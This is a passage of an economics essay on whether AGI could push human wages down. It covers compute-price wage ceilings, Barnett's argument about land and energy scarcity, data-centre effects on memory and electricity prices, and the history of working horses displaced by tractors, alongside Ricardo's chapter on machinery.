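More machines per person can reverse the fall in wages. At 95% automation, going from 9 machines per person to 99 raises the wage from 1 to 18.5, because it takes more people to keep up with so many machines. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. Once machines can do everything, though, the wage is 1 in both columns, and no amount of investment raises it.

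Korinek and Suh think wages depend largely on whether there is a limit to how complex human work can be. If there are always enough very hard tasks left, wages may rise forever. If the human brain's finite capacity sets a limit, full automation eventually arrives and wages collapse. They simulate full automation arriving in 20 years and in 5 years, as well as a scenario in which a burst of automation lowers wages until investment catches up and wages recover. They also find that if society reserves enough jobs for people, perhaps including those of priests and judges, wages could keep growing even when machines could technically do those jobs.

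Restrepo finds a similar premium for scarce skills. If a lack of better algorithms is holding back automation, workers whose jobs AI can't yet do may earn very high wages, but their pay drops suddenly when AI learns the last of their tasks. If a lack of compute is holding it back, wages change more gradually.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the early part of this transition, following the US economy to 2030 with AI doing only cognitive work. In the most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then. Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while other wages are 34% higher. Labour's share of income drops from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The scenarios have no probabilities attached, and they stop at 2030 largely because the model leaves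 out robots.

The 34% is good news for electricians and construction workers, but like the high wages in the middle of the table, it depends on AI being unable to do their work. It is no reason to expect high wages once robots can do it.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) treats a job as a set of core tasks and assumes the job disappears only once AI can do all of them. For a job with five core tasks, drawn independently, there is a 59% chance that AI can do the whole job when it can do 90% of all tasks, and a 95% chance when it can do 99%. Pay in the remaining jobs could keep rising even while average labour income, counting people without work, falls towards zero.

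### Better off than when?

Restrepo's most optimistic claim is that average wages are higher at every point after AGI than before it. He imagines a small but representative group of workers who move to a zone without AGI and produce everything the old way. They would earn what workers earned before AGI. If that were more than they produce in the AGI economy, moving them would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as possible, so the move can't raise output, and the average wage outside the zone must be at least as high as the old one.

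In the bread and wine example, ten people without AI could make five combined units an hour, or half a unit each. With AI, they earn 5/7 of a unit each. If AI improved at winemaking until 2 units of compute could replace an hour of human work in either job, the wage would fall to half a unit. That is the autarky floor, set here by what people could make in an AGI-free zone, as it was set earlier by what they could make from the field.

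The claim depends on several things being true:

- **It concerns the average.** If five of the ten people can only bake and the other five can only make wine, the bakers earn 2/7 of a unit and the winemakers 5/7. The average is still half a unit, but if everyone had earned the same before AI, the bakers have lost more than 40% of their pay.
- **It measures against a world with no compute at all.** In the Korinek and Suh table, wages can fall from 4.3 to 1.0 and still be no lower than they were before there were any machines.
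- **It assumes that a small group can reproduce the old economy in miniature.** Economists call this constant returns to scale.
- **It assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs.** People in the AGI-free zone would need land and energy too, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them.

Restrepo acknowledges the last limitation, though he thinks AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that even if it didn't, total income from wages, land and other scarce inputs would still rise, and that people own those inputs just as they own their labour. This is true of people as a group, but a worker who owns no land would get no income from rising rents.

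Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, their response at the conference where Restrepo presented the work, called the benefit to workers "much less assured". (Neil Thompson of MIT is not the Thompson who modelled the theft of zinc.) They point out that today's economy is already partly automated, so it is unclear whether workers would gain from a move to full automation. Thompson's research with the economist David Autor found that wages have historically fallen when automation takes over the most expert parts of a job. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian also say that Restrepo's results depend on AI replacing materials, space and energy as well as labour. They doubt that owners of AI would have to keep paying workers their marginal product if great wealth gave those owners overwhelming political power.

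These objections seem right to me as far as the wage claim goes, and Restrepo's proof remains correct on its own assumptions.

### The wage in dollars

If a worker's pay is the price of the compute they save, current prices can give a rough idea of what that pay might be, though only as an illustration. The calculation here uses the brain estimates that Restrepo cites and assumes that an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, does about 10^15 operations a second. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that customers were paying $2.74 an hour to rent one in mid-October.

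| Operations a second to match a person | H100s needed | Value of an hour's work |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 1 | $2.74 |
| 10^16 | 10 | $27.40 |
| 10^17 | 100 | $274 |
| 10^18 | 1,000 | $2,740 |

The resulting wage ranges from far below a living wage in a rich country to enough to make almost everybody rich. Uncertainty about rental prices matters much less, since it is about a factor of two, compared with a factor of a thousand for the brain. The median advertised price that week was $3.53, while Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found a median of $1.60 in November for a group of chips from the H100's era.

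AI may also need less computation than the brain to do the same work. Korinek and Suh note that a computer can add two numbers in one operation, while a person probably uses the equivalent of billions. An AI that reviews contracts likewise doesn't have to do everything a lawyer's brain does while reading one.

Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, starts from the computing that AI agents use. Where people and agents are perfect substitutes, meaning that one replaces the other at a fixed rate, the wage can't exceed

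*λ × k × r*

where *r* is the rental price of compute, *k* is the compute an agent uses to do an hour of work, and *λ* is how many agent-hours a human hour is worth. Zhu assumes that a frontier model needs one H100-hour for an hour of work and a small model needs a twentieth of that. With chips at $2 to $5 an hour, and people between half and twice as productive as an agent, the highest possible wage ranges from $0.05 to $10 an hour. At October's price of $2.74, someone exactly as productive as the agent could earn at most $2.74 competing with the frontier model and about 14 cents competing with the small one.

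Zhu describes these numbers as illustrative too, and they apply only to tasks that AI can do well enough to replace a person. A paralegal whose drafting is worth $2 an hour may still earn a good living from the parts of the job that AI can't do. Zhu expects some workers to move towards such tasks, but there would be no such tasks if AI could do everything.

Whether the ceiling stays where it is depends on the price of compute, which has been rising lately. In the spring, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rental prices were up 40% as demand for AI agents surged. That supports Noah Smith's view that demand can keep compute expensive, at least for a while. But *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) estimated in June that buying and running an H100 costs $1.89 an hour, almost the same as the $1.87 it found on a rental marketplace. If that estimate is about right, October's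 buyers were paying well above cost, which gives companies a reason to add capacity.

The compute needed for a given task is also falling, which has probably mattered more than improvements in hardware. Thompson and colleagues cite research finding that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as 22,000 times more compute would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. They expect hardware progress to slow and think algorithms must eventually reach limits too, so full automation could take a long time.

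Econlib, which defends the comparative advantage argument, concedes that the wage floor drops as compute gets cheaper, but argues that the decline may soon reach a physical limit. The cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024, but today's transistor gates are spaced about 48 nanometres apart and the smallest possible gate is about 0.34 nanometres, which leaves perhaps a 140-fold improvement. This isn't very reassuring, because 140 is a ratio of lengths, and the number of transistors that fit on a given area could in principle grow by more. The estimate also leaves out algorithms, which have been the larger source of savings.

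Suppose a person needs $2 an hour to live. If replacing them takes 10^16 operations a second, they can earn that much until the cost of computing falls about 14-fold from October's level. If it takes 10^18, the cost would have to fall about 1,400-fold, and if it takes 10^15, a fall of less than a third would be enough to push their wage below $2.

That calculation holds the cost of living fixed, which is too pessimistic if AI makes the things people buy. In Restrepo's model, an hour of human work buys whatever the compute it saves could have made, so cheaper compute lowers dollar wages and prices together. A worker's wage can still buy less food and housing if AI gets better at their job without getting equally better at producing those things, or if producing them requires something that more compute can't supply.

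## What happens to pay when people and machines compete for land and energy?

In Restrepo's model, compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. But machines also use land and energy, which people need to live. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) examines how this could affect pay. He accepts that people would still gain from trading with AI, but argues that the gain need not be enough to buy food.

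### Adding land to the economy

Barnett starts from a standard formula for an economy's output, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

*Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c*

Here *Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and railways, and *W* is land. The exponents add up to 1, and each is the share of total income that goes to its input. Land stands for any essential input that investment can't produce more of. AGI, as Barnett defines it, can replace human workers in every task, so each AI worker adds to *L* just as a person would.

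The wage in this formula equals labour's marginal product, *aY/L*, which is labour's share of output divided by the number of human and artificial workers.

Suppose labour gets 60% of income, capital 30% and land 10%. If AI multiplies the workforce by ten before anyone builds more factories, the wage falls to 40% of what it was, because ten times as many workers share the same equipment and land. Barnett thinks a crash like this could happen soon after AGI arrives, because compute can grow faster than other physical capital. The world's stock of compute doubles every few years, while doubling the US railway network would take extensive planning and many permits.

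But AI workers can build factories too. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage recovers to 79% of its original level. It would recover completely if land could grow as well. Barnett asks readers to imagine a second Earth with a copy of every worker, tool and field. The two Earths would produce twice as much as one, and each worker would earn the same as before.

Nobody can copy the land, however, so wages keep falling as labour and capital grow together:

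| Growth in workers and capital | Output | Wage | Rent on a hectare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 7.9 times | 79% | 7.9 times |
| 1,000 times | 501 times | 50% | 501 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 251,000 times | 25% | 251,000 times |

Barnett thinks the world worked like this for thousands of years. Good farmland was scarce, technology improved slowly, and population growth pushed wages down to subsistence. The Industrial Revolution ended that pattern because innovation began to outpace population growth.

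### Why progress could hide the fall

With a land share of 10%, the drag on wages is weak. The number of workers and the stock of capital would have to grow a millionfold to cut the wage to a quarter of its starting level, and a fourfold improvement in technology would offset that. Even if workers and capital doubled every year, wages would hold steady as long as technology improved by 7.2% a year.

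Barnett thinks AI could plausibly speed up research by that much or more. He thinks wages might hold steady or rise for many years after companies deploy AGI widely.

He doesn't think this can last, because technology has physical limits. Growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress slows, more machines on the same land will lower wages again.

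This shows that the growth must end but gives little indication of when. A limit that might be thousands of years away can't support a forecast for this century. Wages would collapse that soon only if AI multiplied much faster than technology improved, or if technology stalled long before it reached its physical limits.

Korinek and Suh get a gloomier result when they add a fixed input to their model, which they call minerals or matter and give 10% of income. In their slowest scenario, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so people always have some tasks that machines can't do. Wages keep growing without the fixed input, but with it they peak after about ten years, and after 25 years people no longer earn a premium for being scarce. The fixed input lowers the return on new machines, so investment can't keep pace with automation.

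### The wage measured in land

The table above measures wages in goods. The same formula gives a much larger fall when we measure wages by how much land they can rent.

The rent on a unit of land is land's marginal product, *cY/W*. Dividing the wage by the rent gives

*w / r = (a × W) / (c × L)*

When the wage is divided by the rent on land, output, technology and capital all cancel out. Better technology makes an hour of work and a hectare of land more productive by the same proportion, so a worker's wage rents no more land than before. If the number of workers grows a millionfold, the wage rents a millionth as much land. Dividing the wage by the return on the fixed input in Korinek and Suh's equations gives the same kind of result, with people and machines added together in place of *L*.

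If an economy starts with two hectares of land per worker, the shares above imply that a year's wage rents twelve hectares for the year. After a millionfold expansion, a year's wage rents 0.12 square metres, about the area of two sheets of office paper.

The size of the fall depends on how easily labour and capital can stand in for land. The Cobb-Douglas formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. This table shows what a millionfold expansion does at other values, with land still starting at 10% of income:

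| Elasticity between land and other inputs | Wage in goods | Wage in land |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (land is harder to replace) | one ten-billionth | one trillionth |
| 1 (Barnett's formula) | 25% | one millionth |
| 2 (land is easier to replace) | 90% | one thousandth |

If land is hard to replace, a shortage of it limits the whole economy. In the first row, output grows only tenfold despite a million times as much labour and capital. If land is easy to replace, the shortage hardly affects how many manufactured goods workers can buy, but they still lose nearly all their ability to rent land.

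Which measure matters for survival depends on what is needed to produce food. If farmers can always use more machines and less land, food behaves like other goods, and the second column is the better guide. But crops need sunlight, and the amount they receive depends on the area they cover, which limits how far machines can replace land.

### One person's land and energy

A human body runs on about 100 watts, which comes to 2.4 kilowatt-hours, or roughly 2,000 food calories, a day. A commenter on *What about the horses* (2025), Maxwell Tabarrok's reply to Barnett and other critics, calls this energy requirement our "biologically-imposed minimum wage".

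The land that grows this food receives far more energy than that. For a rough estimate, assume that:

- feeding one person takes 2,000 square metres of cropland, which is about an equal share of the world's total
- each square metre gets 200 watts of sunlight, averaged over day and night
- a good solar farm turns a tenth of that into electricity, allowing for the gaps between panels.

| | Power |
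|---|---|
| One person's metabolism | 100 watts |
| Electricity from solar panels on the cropland that feeds them | 40,000 watts |
| Sunlight falling on that cropland | 400,000 watts |

So the panels would produce about 400 times as much power as the person's body uses. Any of these assumptions could be off by a factor of two or three without changing the conclusion much.

It is far less certain how many workers that electricity could run. The commenter imagines AI systems that outperform the best humans on 10 watts each, so 40 kilowatts would run 4,000 of them. Today's chips need much more power. If an Nvidia H100 draws about a kilowatt, including cooling and its share of the server, the field would power 40 of them. On the lowest of the brain estimates that Restrepo cites, those 40 chips could match 40 people. On the highest, matching one person would take 1,000 chips and the cropland that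 feeds 25 people. A landowner with today's hardware might therefore still do better to grow food, but running AI becomes more attractive as chips become more efficient.

Better farming would delay the point at which wages can no longer rent enough land to feed a person. If factories could turn electricity into food without any loss, today's solar panels would need only five square metres to supply the 100 watts of food energy a person needs. Even perfect panels would need about half a square metre, the area on which 100 watts of sunlight falls. In the example where the wage initially rents twelve hectares, it would no longer rent the 2,000 square metres of cropland once the workforce had grown 60 times, five square metres once it had grown 24,000 times, or half a square metre once it had grown 240,000 times.

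Those thresholds assume that the supply of usable land and energy doesn't grow. Nuclear power, or solar panels in orbit, could give people energy without using farmland. These sources would also give AI more energy, so people would gain only if supply grew faster than the number of AI workers.

### Why wages could settle below subsistence

In an economy with only human workers, wages can't stay below what people need to live, which Barnett calls a natural floor. If wages fall below that floor, some workers die, labour becomes scarcer, and wages rise again.

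If AI can replace people in every job, the supply of labour no longer depends on people surviving. Companies will keep adding AI workers as long as each one earns more than its upkeep costs, so wages can fall as low as that upkeep. Barnett expects it to be lower than a person's. People get tired and lose concentration, so even an AI no more energy-efficient than a brain could do more work with the same energy.

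In the commenter's example, an AI system takes 10 watts to produce and maintain and is twice as good at economics as the best human economist. An hour of the economist's work is then worth half an hour of the AI's, so the economist's pay would buy only 5 of the 100 watts they need.

Korinek and Suh's model gives a similar wage floor, measured in money. Owners build more machines until each earns just enough to cover its wear and the return savers require. In their simulations, wear is 10% a year and savers require 4%, so a machine that can do one person's work rents for 14% of its price each year, and the person's wage equals that rent. If such a machine cost $10,000, the wage would be $1,400 a year.

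Technology doesn't appear in that calculation, which weakens some of Barnett's short-run optimism. When technology improves, machines become more profitable, and owners build more of them until the return falls back to 14%. In this model, progress can raise wages only until investment catches up, and cheaper machines then lower the wage floor.

Barnett guesses that the chance of human wages falling below subsistence is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He doesn't calculate these odds from the model. He allows for regulations that protect human jobs, customers who prefer to deal with people, and reluctance to trust AI with management and government.

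### Wages aren't welfare

Barnett stresses that he is forecasting wages. He remains broadly optimistic about how people will live, since they could receive dividends, government welfare or charity.

By his own formula, that other income could be large. After a millionfold expansion, output is 251,000 times higher, and landowners get a tenth of it. If everyone alive before AI owned an equal share of the land, each would receive about 25,000 times the old average income in rent, even though wages had fallen to a quarter of their old level. They could still afford food, because an equal share of the rent always pays for the use of an equal share of the land.

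So in this model, owning land matters far more than having a job. Someone who owns the field that feeds them can keep farming it or lease it to an AI company for a very high rent. A tenant farmer has to match the AI company's offer to keep the land. Barnett thinks people could also lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution. If that happened, their wages would be too low to fall back on.

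### Smith and his critics agree about energy

Noah Smith accepts that competition for shared resources could defeat his argument that people can keep well-paid work. AI might become so valuable, he wrote on Noahpinion, that its owners bid up energy prices until people can't afford fuel, electricity, manufactured goods or even food. He thinks engines replaced working horses because engines made better use of the land and human care that horses needed.

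Smith gives two cases in which something similar happened to people. Agribusiness takes most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. In India in the late 1800s, farmers grew cash crops for distant buyers, and many think this worsened a famine that killed millions. Smith blames market forces in both cases for sending local resources to rich people far away.

The Indian case is closer to Barnett's worry, because land that could have fed local people went to better-paying customers. The Colorado River is a weaker example, because old legal claims decide much of who gets its water. Outbidding households isn't the only reason farms have it.

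Salib and Goldstein agree that trade stops protecting people if the AI is short of energy. Their test is whether a person or the AI uses less energy to do a given job.

The effect on pay depends on what counts as the person's energy. If someone works eight hours a day, their metabolism uses about 0.3 kilowatt-hours for each hour of work, far less than a machine that needed 5 kilowatt-hours to do the same work. But if solar panels could replace the cropland that feeds the person, they would generate 120 kilowatt-hours for the AI for each hour the person works, far more than the machine needs. The 0.3 figure is closer to the truth as long as there is spare land for panels, and the 120 figure is closer once there isn't.

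Smith replies that governments would step in and that chips are too hard to make for energy to be the main limit. Both replies could hold for a long time, but people and machines would still draw on the same supply of energy.

### How much depends on AI being a perfect substitute?

The economist Philip Trammell set out on the Effective Altruism Forum when full automation would lower wages. He asks what happens to output if labour and capital both double, and how closely AI can substitute for people:

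| If labour and capital double, output ... | AI replaces people imperfectly | AI and people are perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| less than doubles | wages could go either way | wages fall |
| doubles | wages rise | wages could go either way |
| more than doubles | wages rise | wages rise |

Wages reliably fall only when natural resources are scarce enough to hold back output and AI is close to a perfect substitute for human labor. Barnett commented that these are almost exactly his own conditions. He and Trammell mainly disagree about how likely those conditions are. Trammell points out that only a small share of output currently pays for natural resources, so he thinks scarcity holds back output only weakly as long as the economy doesn't move too far from where it is today, but a millionfold expansion would move it very far.

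Trammell also addresses the common worry that nobody will pay you a decent wage if a robot can do your job for the price of a kilowatt-hour. He argues that if a kilowatt-hour can do that much, electricity will become expensive, and the robot won't undercut you. Higher power prices would protect people's wages from the robot, but they would also make it more expensive to heat their homes and produce their food.

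He gives another reason that wages might fall, even without a shortage of land. Some capital works alone, and some, such as tools and vehicles, helps people work. If technology improves much faster for the first kind, owners will move their capital into it, and people will have fewer tools to work with. Owners could also switch land from farms to solar panels.

Tabarrok, in *What about the horses*, disputes the assumption that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, which would require AI to be better than people by the same factor at every task. If one AI is worth 1,000 software engineers but only two economists, people can specialise in economics. He notes that even workers with and without a college degree are imperfect substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution just under 2, and he expects AI and people to be less alike than those two groups.

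Barnett's formula gives a very different result if the elasticity of substitution between people and AI is 2. If AI workers come to outnumber people by a million to one, and capital grows in step with the combined workforce, a person's wage measured in goods rises about 250-fold. But land rent rises about 250,000-fold, so the wage rents only about a thousandth as much land as before.

In that world, people would be very rich in anything that factories could make with little land, but they might be unable to rent a garden. Tabarrok's optimism would be justified if technology had let factories make food without fields. Otherwise, most people would have to own land or get help from someone who did. In the example where a wage initially rents twelve hectares, it would now rent 120 square metres. That is too little for today's farming, but far more than the five square metres of solar panels per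 person that a perfectly efficient food factory would need.

Tabarrok concedes that more AI wouldn't guarantee higher wages, since the things people make might become so abundant that their prices fall faster than output per worker rises. The commenters mostly attack his assumption that the differences between people and AI will last. One asks what would happen if AI systems had humanlike bodies that were better at everything and used less energy. These systems could still be better by different factors at different tasks, so people could still have a comparative advantage by Tabarrok's definition, but there might be few jobs left in which their work was worth even the 100 watts they use.

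### Is AI outbidding people already?

Steven Byrnes doesn't expect a shortage of resources to limit AI for long. In the comments on *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (2025), he argues that if a component runs short, people or AIs will redesign the product to avoid it. He says human-level computing needs nothing rarer than the sugar, water and oxygen that brains use, and that there is plenty of open land for solar panels. Another commenter replied that redesigning much of the AI supply chain would take years of work that can't all happen at once, and that the slowest input would limit the pace until then.

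Memory chips have been an example of this competition in 2026. AI data centres use huge numbers of them, and phone and computer makers have had to compete for the rest. In *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*, a forecast by the market research firm IDC, Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026) expected the average phone price to rise 27.6% this year to $581. In December, IDC forecast a slightly smaller 14% fall in shipments, but a further 16.5% price rise in 2027 to $682, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*. That would make the average phone about 50% more expensive than in 2025.

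The cheapest phones are disappearing fastest. IDC expects about 180 million phones under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. People with little money have lost out to far richer buyers, much as one would expect from Barnett's argument.

However, memory differs from land because manufacturers can build more factories to make it, and because people can go without a new phone. Korinek and Suh count chips and the equipment that makes them among the reproducible inputs that may hold AI back in the short term. IDC already expects a slight recovery in phone and computer sales in 2028, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026).

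Electricity is closer to a necessity. The grid operator PJM serves 66 million people in the eastern United States and runs the country's largest electricity market. In *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*, Howland (2026) reported in August that PJM's wholesale power costs had risen 46% to $56.7 billion so far this year. The data centers' 9% share is about $5 billion, which would explain less than a third of the increase even if none of it had existed a year earlier.

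Data centres have had a much bigger effect on capacity charges, which fund payments to power stations for being available when demand peaks. In July, Howland (2026) reported in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* that PJM's independent market monitor had tied nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centres. By November, the monitor and state consumer advocates wanted PJM to postpone its December auction, warning that going ahead could cost consumers billions unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

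Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, argue that household bills in the region rose about 20% mainly because PJM designed its auctions badly and misjudged supply and demand, rather than because of data centres. They estimate that PJM's modelling errors will cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Demand from data centres could also be part of the cause, since a badly designed auction can turn a moderate rise in demand into a very large rise in price. If the auction design is most of the problem, PJM could fix it without AI using less power.

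AI's demand for land is still tiny by comparison. A one-gigawatt data centre running entirely on solar power would need about 50 square kilometres of panels. On the assumptions used above, the same area of cropland would feed 25,000 people. The panels for a thousand such data centres would cover an area equal to about 0.3% of the world's cropland, and companies could put them in deserts where nobody farms.

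That margin would last for generations at ordinary rates of growth, but not for long at the rates Byrnes expects. If the area doubled every year, it would go from 0.3% to the equivalent of all the world's cropland in a little over eight years. In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, Byrnes describes supply and demand for AI both growing rapidly until solar cells and factories cover the surface of the Earth.

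## Why did comparative advantage not save working horses, and are people different?

American farmers have already taken land away from one group of workers, horses and mules. In 1915, these animals ate the crops from about 93 million acres of US cropland, according to *Reshaping the Landscape*, Olmstead and Rhode's (2001) history of the farm tractor. Between 1880 and 1920, working animals ate more than a quarter of the US harvest. By 1960 they needed only 5 million acres, and farmers used most of the land this freed to grow food and fibre for people.

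Engines pulled far better than horses, but horses still had a comparative advantage in some jobs, and it didn't keep them at work. The economist Wassily Leontief expected the role of human workers to shrink in the same way, as Brynjolfsson and McAfee recount in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*. So far he has been wrong. US unemployment passed 10% in 1982 and has mostly stayed far below that since. But horses also benefited from new machines for a long time before engines replaced them.

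### Railways made work for horses

The number of horses and mules in the United States rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, while railways replaced the stagecoach. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a LessWrong post, describes a similar case in England. A horse towing a canal boat could move about 50 times as much as a horse pulling a cart, so some people expected canals to put horses out of work. But cheaper transport led people to ship far more goods, and the total demand for horses held steady or grew.

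Steam railways replaced many horse-drawn coaches, but they also created work for horses. In early 1830, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester. By 1833, with a railway on the route, there was one. But trains brought passengers and freight to stations, and horses were needed to carry them the last few miles. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

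England's working horses peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell to fewer than two million by 1924, according to a passage by the economic historian Gregory Clark quoted in The Geography of Transport Systems. The decline followed a century of evidence against predictions that the working horse would disappear.

### Tractors took over one job at a time

On US farms, the number of horses and mules peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell below 3 million by 1960. The number of horses off farms fell sooner, from about 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 by 1925.

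The first petrol tractors were huge and could plough but couldn't weed between rows of growing crops. A 1915 tractor sales booklet told farmers they would always have to keep some horses for light jobs. This was good advice for a long time. Even in 1940, four-fifths of farms with a tractor also kept horses or mules.

Manufacturers removed the tractor's limitations one by one. The Farmall of 1924 could work among growing row crops, and a new kind of drive shaft let it power the equipment it towed. One maker introduced rubber tyres in 1932. These made tractors useful for hauling, and within six years 95% of new tractors had rubber tyres. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that by the early 1940s most farms no longer needed any horses.

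| Year | Pulling power of farm animals (million horsepower) | Pulling power of tractors (million horsepower) | Tractors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 21.0 | 2.5 | 11% |
| 1930 | 16.5 | 11.0 | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.6 | 25.0 | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.7 | 54.9 | 88% |
| 1960 | 3.0 | 86.3 | 97% |

By 1954, tractors outnumbered horses and mules, about 4.7 million to 4.1 million, according to that year's agricultural census (Southeast AgNet, 2026).

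Farm horses lost their work even though demand for pulling power grew. Farmers used more than four times as much of it in 1960 as in 1910, on roughly the same amount of cropland. Brynjolfsson and McAfee argue that unlimited human wants, which economists often cite in answer to fears about automation, don't guarantee employment, because even infinite demand for transport would have done little for horses once engines could supply it.

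### Worth less than its keep

*Learning (more) from horse employment history* explains the mechanism with an invented example. A horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles of freight (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile). A tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse gives up 5 ton-miles to plough an acre and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing.

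Suppose a farmer has one of each and three acres to plough every day, and rents out any spare capacity for haulage:

| | Tractor's ploughing | Horse's ploughing | Haulage to rent out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tractor alone | 3 acres | none | 20 ton-miles |
| Tractor and horse | 2 acres | 1 acre | 30 ton-miles |

The horse adds 10 ton-miles a day, so if haulage pays 10 cents a ton-mile, the horse is worth a dollar a day. If competition from trucks pushes the price down to 4 cents, it is worth 40 cents. A farmer who spends 60 cents a day keeping the horse is then better off without it, even though its comparative advantage hasn't changed. As Clark puts it, there was always some wage at which every horse could have stayed in work, but that wage didn't pay for their feed.

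But feed also got cheaper, and the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930. A commenter on the post asked why the value of a horse's work should have fallen faster than the cost of feeding it, when tractors were lowering both. The author answered that costs other than feed probably mattered most, including the stable, the vet and the farmer's time.

The figures in Olmstead and Rhode fit that answer. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that by 1944, compared with 1917 to 1921, tractors were saving farmers about 940 million hours a year of field work and another 760 million hours of animal care, which horses need even when there is no work for them.

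People have costs of that kind as well, such as housing and medical care, which cheaper food wouldn't reduce.

The price of horses also fell in places that had hardly any tractors. Only 1.3% of farms in the East South Central states, such as Alabama and Mississippi, reported a tractor in 1925, but the price of a horse there had already halved since 1920. Farmers and city businesses elsewhere were selling animals they no longer needed, and Caterpillar's dealers in California shipped horses they had taken in part-exchange to the South. Southern farmers kept using horses for longer because they had become so cheap. Similarly, people whose jobs machines have not taken over could keep those jobs but earn less, because workers displaced by machines elsewhere would compete for the same work.

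### Owners stopped breeding them

Most horses didn't go to the slaughterhouse, at least at first. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, calculated that 314,000 horses and mules disappeared from US farms in 1940 and that federally inspected plants slaughtered only 6% of that number. The share rose to about 49% in 1956, and most of the meat went into dog and cat food, but the population had already fallen by 44% between 1920 and 1940.

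The number of working horses fell because breeders raised too few foals to replace the animals that died. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that when the price of a grown horse fell by a lasting 10% relative to the cost of raising one, the number of foals per animal fell by roughly 7 to 9%. By the mid-1920s, several major breeding states typically had less than a third as many registered stallions as ten years earlier. According to the government's 1931 agricultural yearbook, breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million foals needed each year to keep numbers steady.

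Farmers shifted new investment away from horses well before they stopped using them. In the mid-1920s, animals still did most farm work but made up only 15 to 30% of new investment in farm power. The average age of the animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12 in 1935.

Something like this could happen with people. Employers who expect AI to get better have a reason to stop training beginners long before they can do without experienced staff. A drop in hiring of young workers would then be an earlier sign of displacement than a drop in total employment.

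Farmers also kept many horses they didn't need, partly out of affection. In Csorba's figures for 1956, about two-thirds of the farms that still used horses or mules worked them fewer than ten days that year.

### Ricardo on machinery

Ricardo himself came to believe that machines could hurt workers. In 1819, he told the House of Commons that machinery didn't lessen the demand for labour. Two years later, he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of his *Principles*, where he said he had been mistaken.

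Ricardo imagines a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 is in food and other necessities used to pay workers for a year. The workers produce goods worth £15,000 that year, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves £2,000 of profit.

The next year, the capitalist sets half of the workers to building a machine. He ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500, so he is as rich as before, and he still takes his £2,000 profit. That leaves only £5,500 of goods to pay workers the following year, so more than half of them lose their jobs. As long as the machine helps the remaining workers produce £7,500 of goods a year, the capitalist has no reason to return to the old method.

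Ricardo gives another example in which horses take the place of the machine. A farmer who employs a hundred men finds that the food of fifty of them could instead support horses, which would produce more. He gains by switching, and unless his income rises enough to employ the men as well, they become "redundant". This is the competition for land that Barnett worries about, with people losing to horses instead of to AI.

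None of this contradicts Ricardo's chapter on trade, where he assumes that everyone has a job. In his chapter on machinery, the money that pays workers can shrink.

Ricardo didn't want to discourage machines. He thought that in practice they arrive gradually, and that cheaper goods would help the rich save and invest more, which would eventually restore the demand for labour. He also argued that a country that rejected machines would drive its capital abroad, where it would employ none of the country's workers, whereas machines at home would still employ some because "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men". AGI would remove the need for that assistance. In a private letter of 1821, Ricardo wrote that if machines could do all the work that people do, there would be no demand for labour. This is a little overstated, since in Restrepo's model people still earn something for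 the compute they save.

Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) say in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that the cotton industry may have changed Ricardo's mind. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and about 300 by 1795. Plentiful, cheap yarn created well-paid jobs for people who wove it into cloth on handlooms at home, much as railways created jobs for horses. Then factories adopted power looms, and weavers' real wages fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820. Acemoglu and Johnson think that ordinary workers didn't share widely in the gains from industry until after about 1850. By then, most of the weavers who lost out would have been old or dead.

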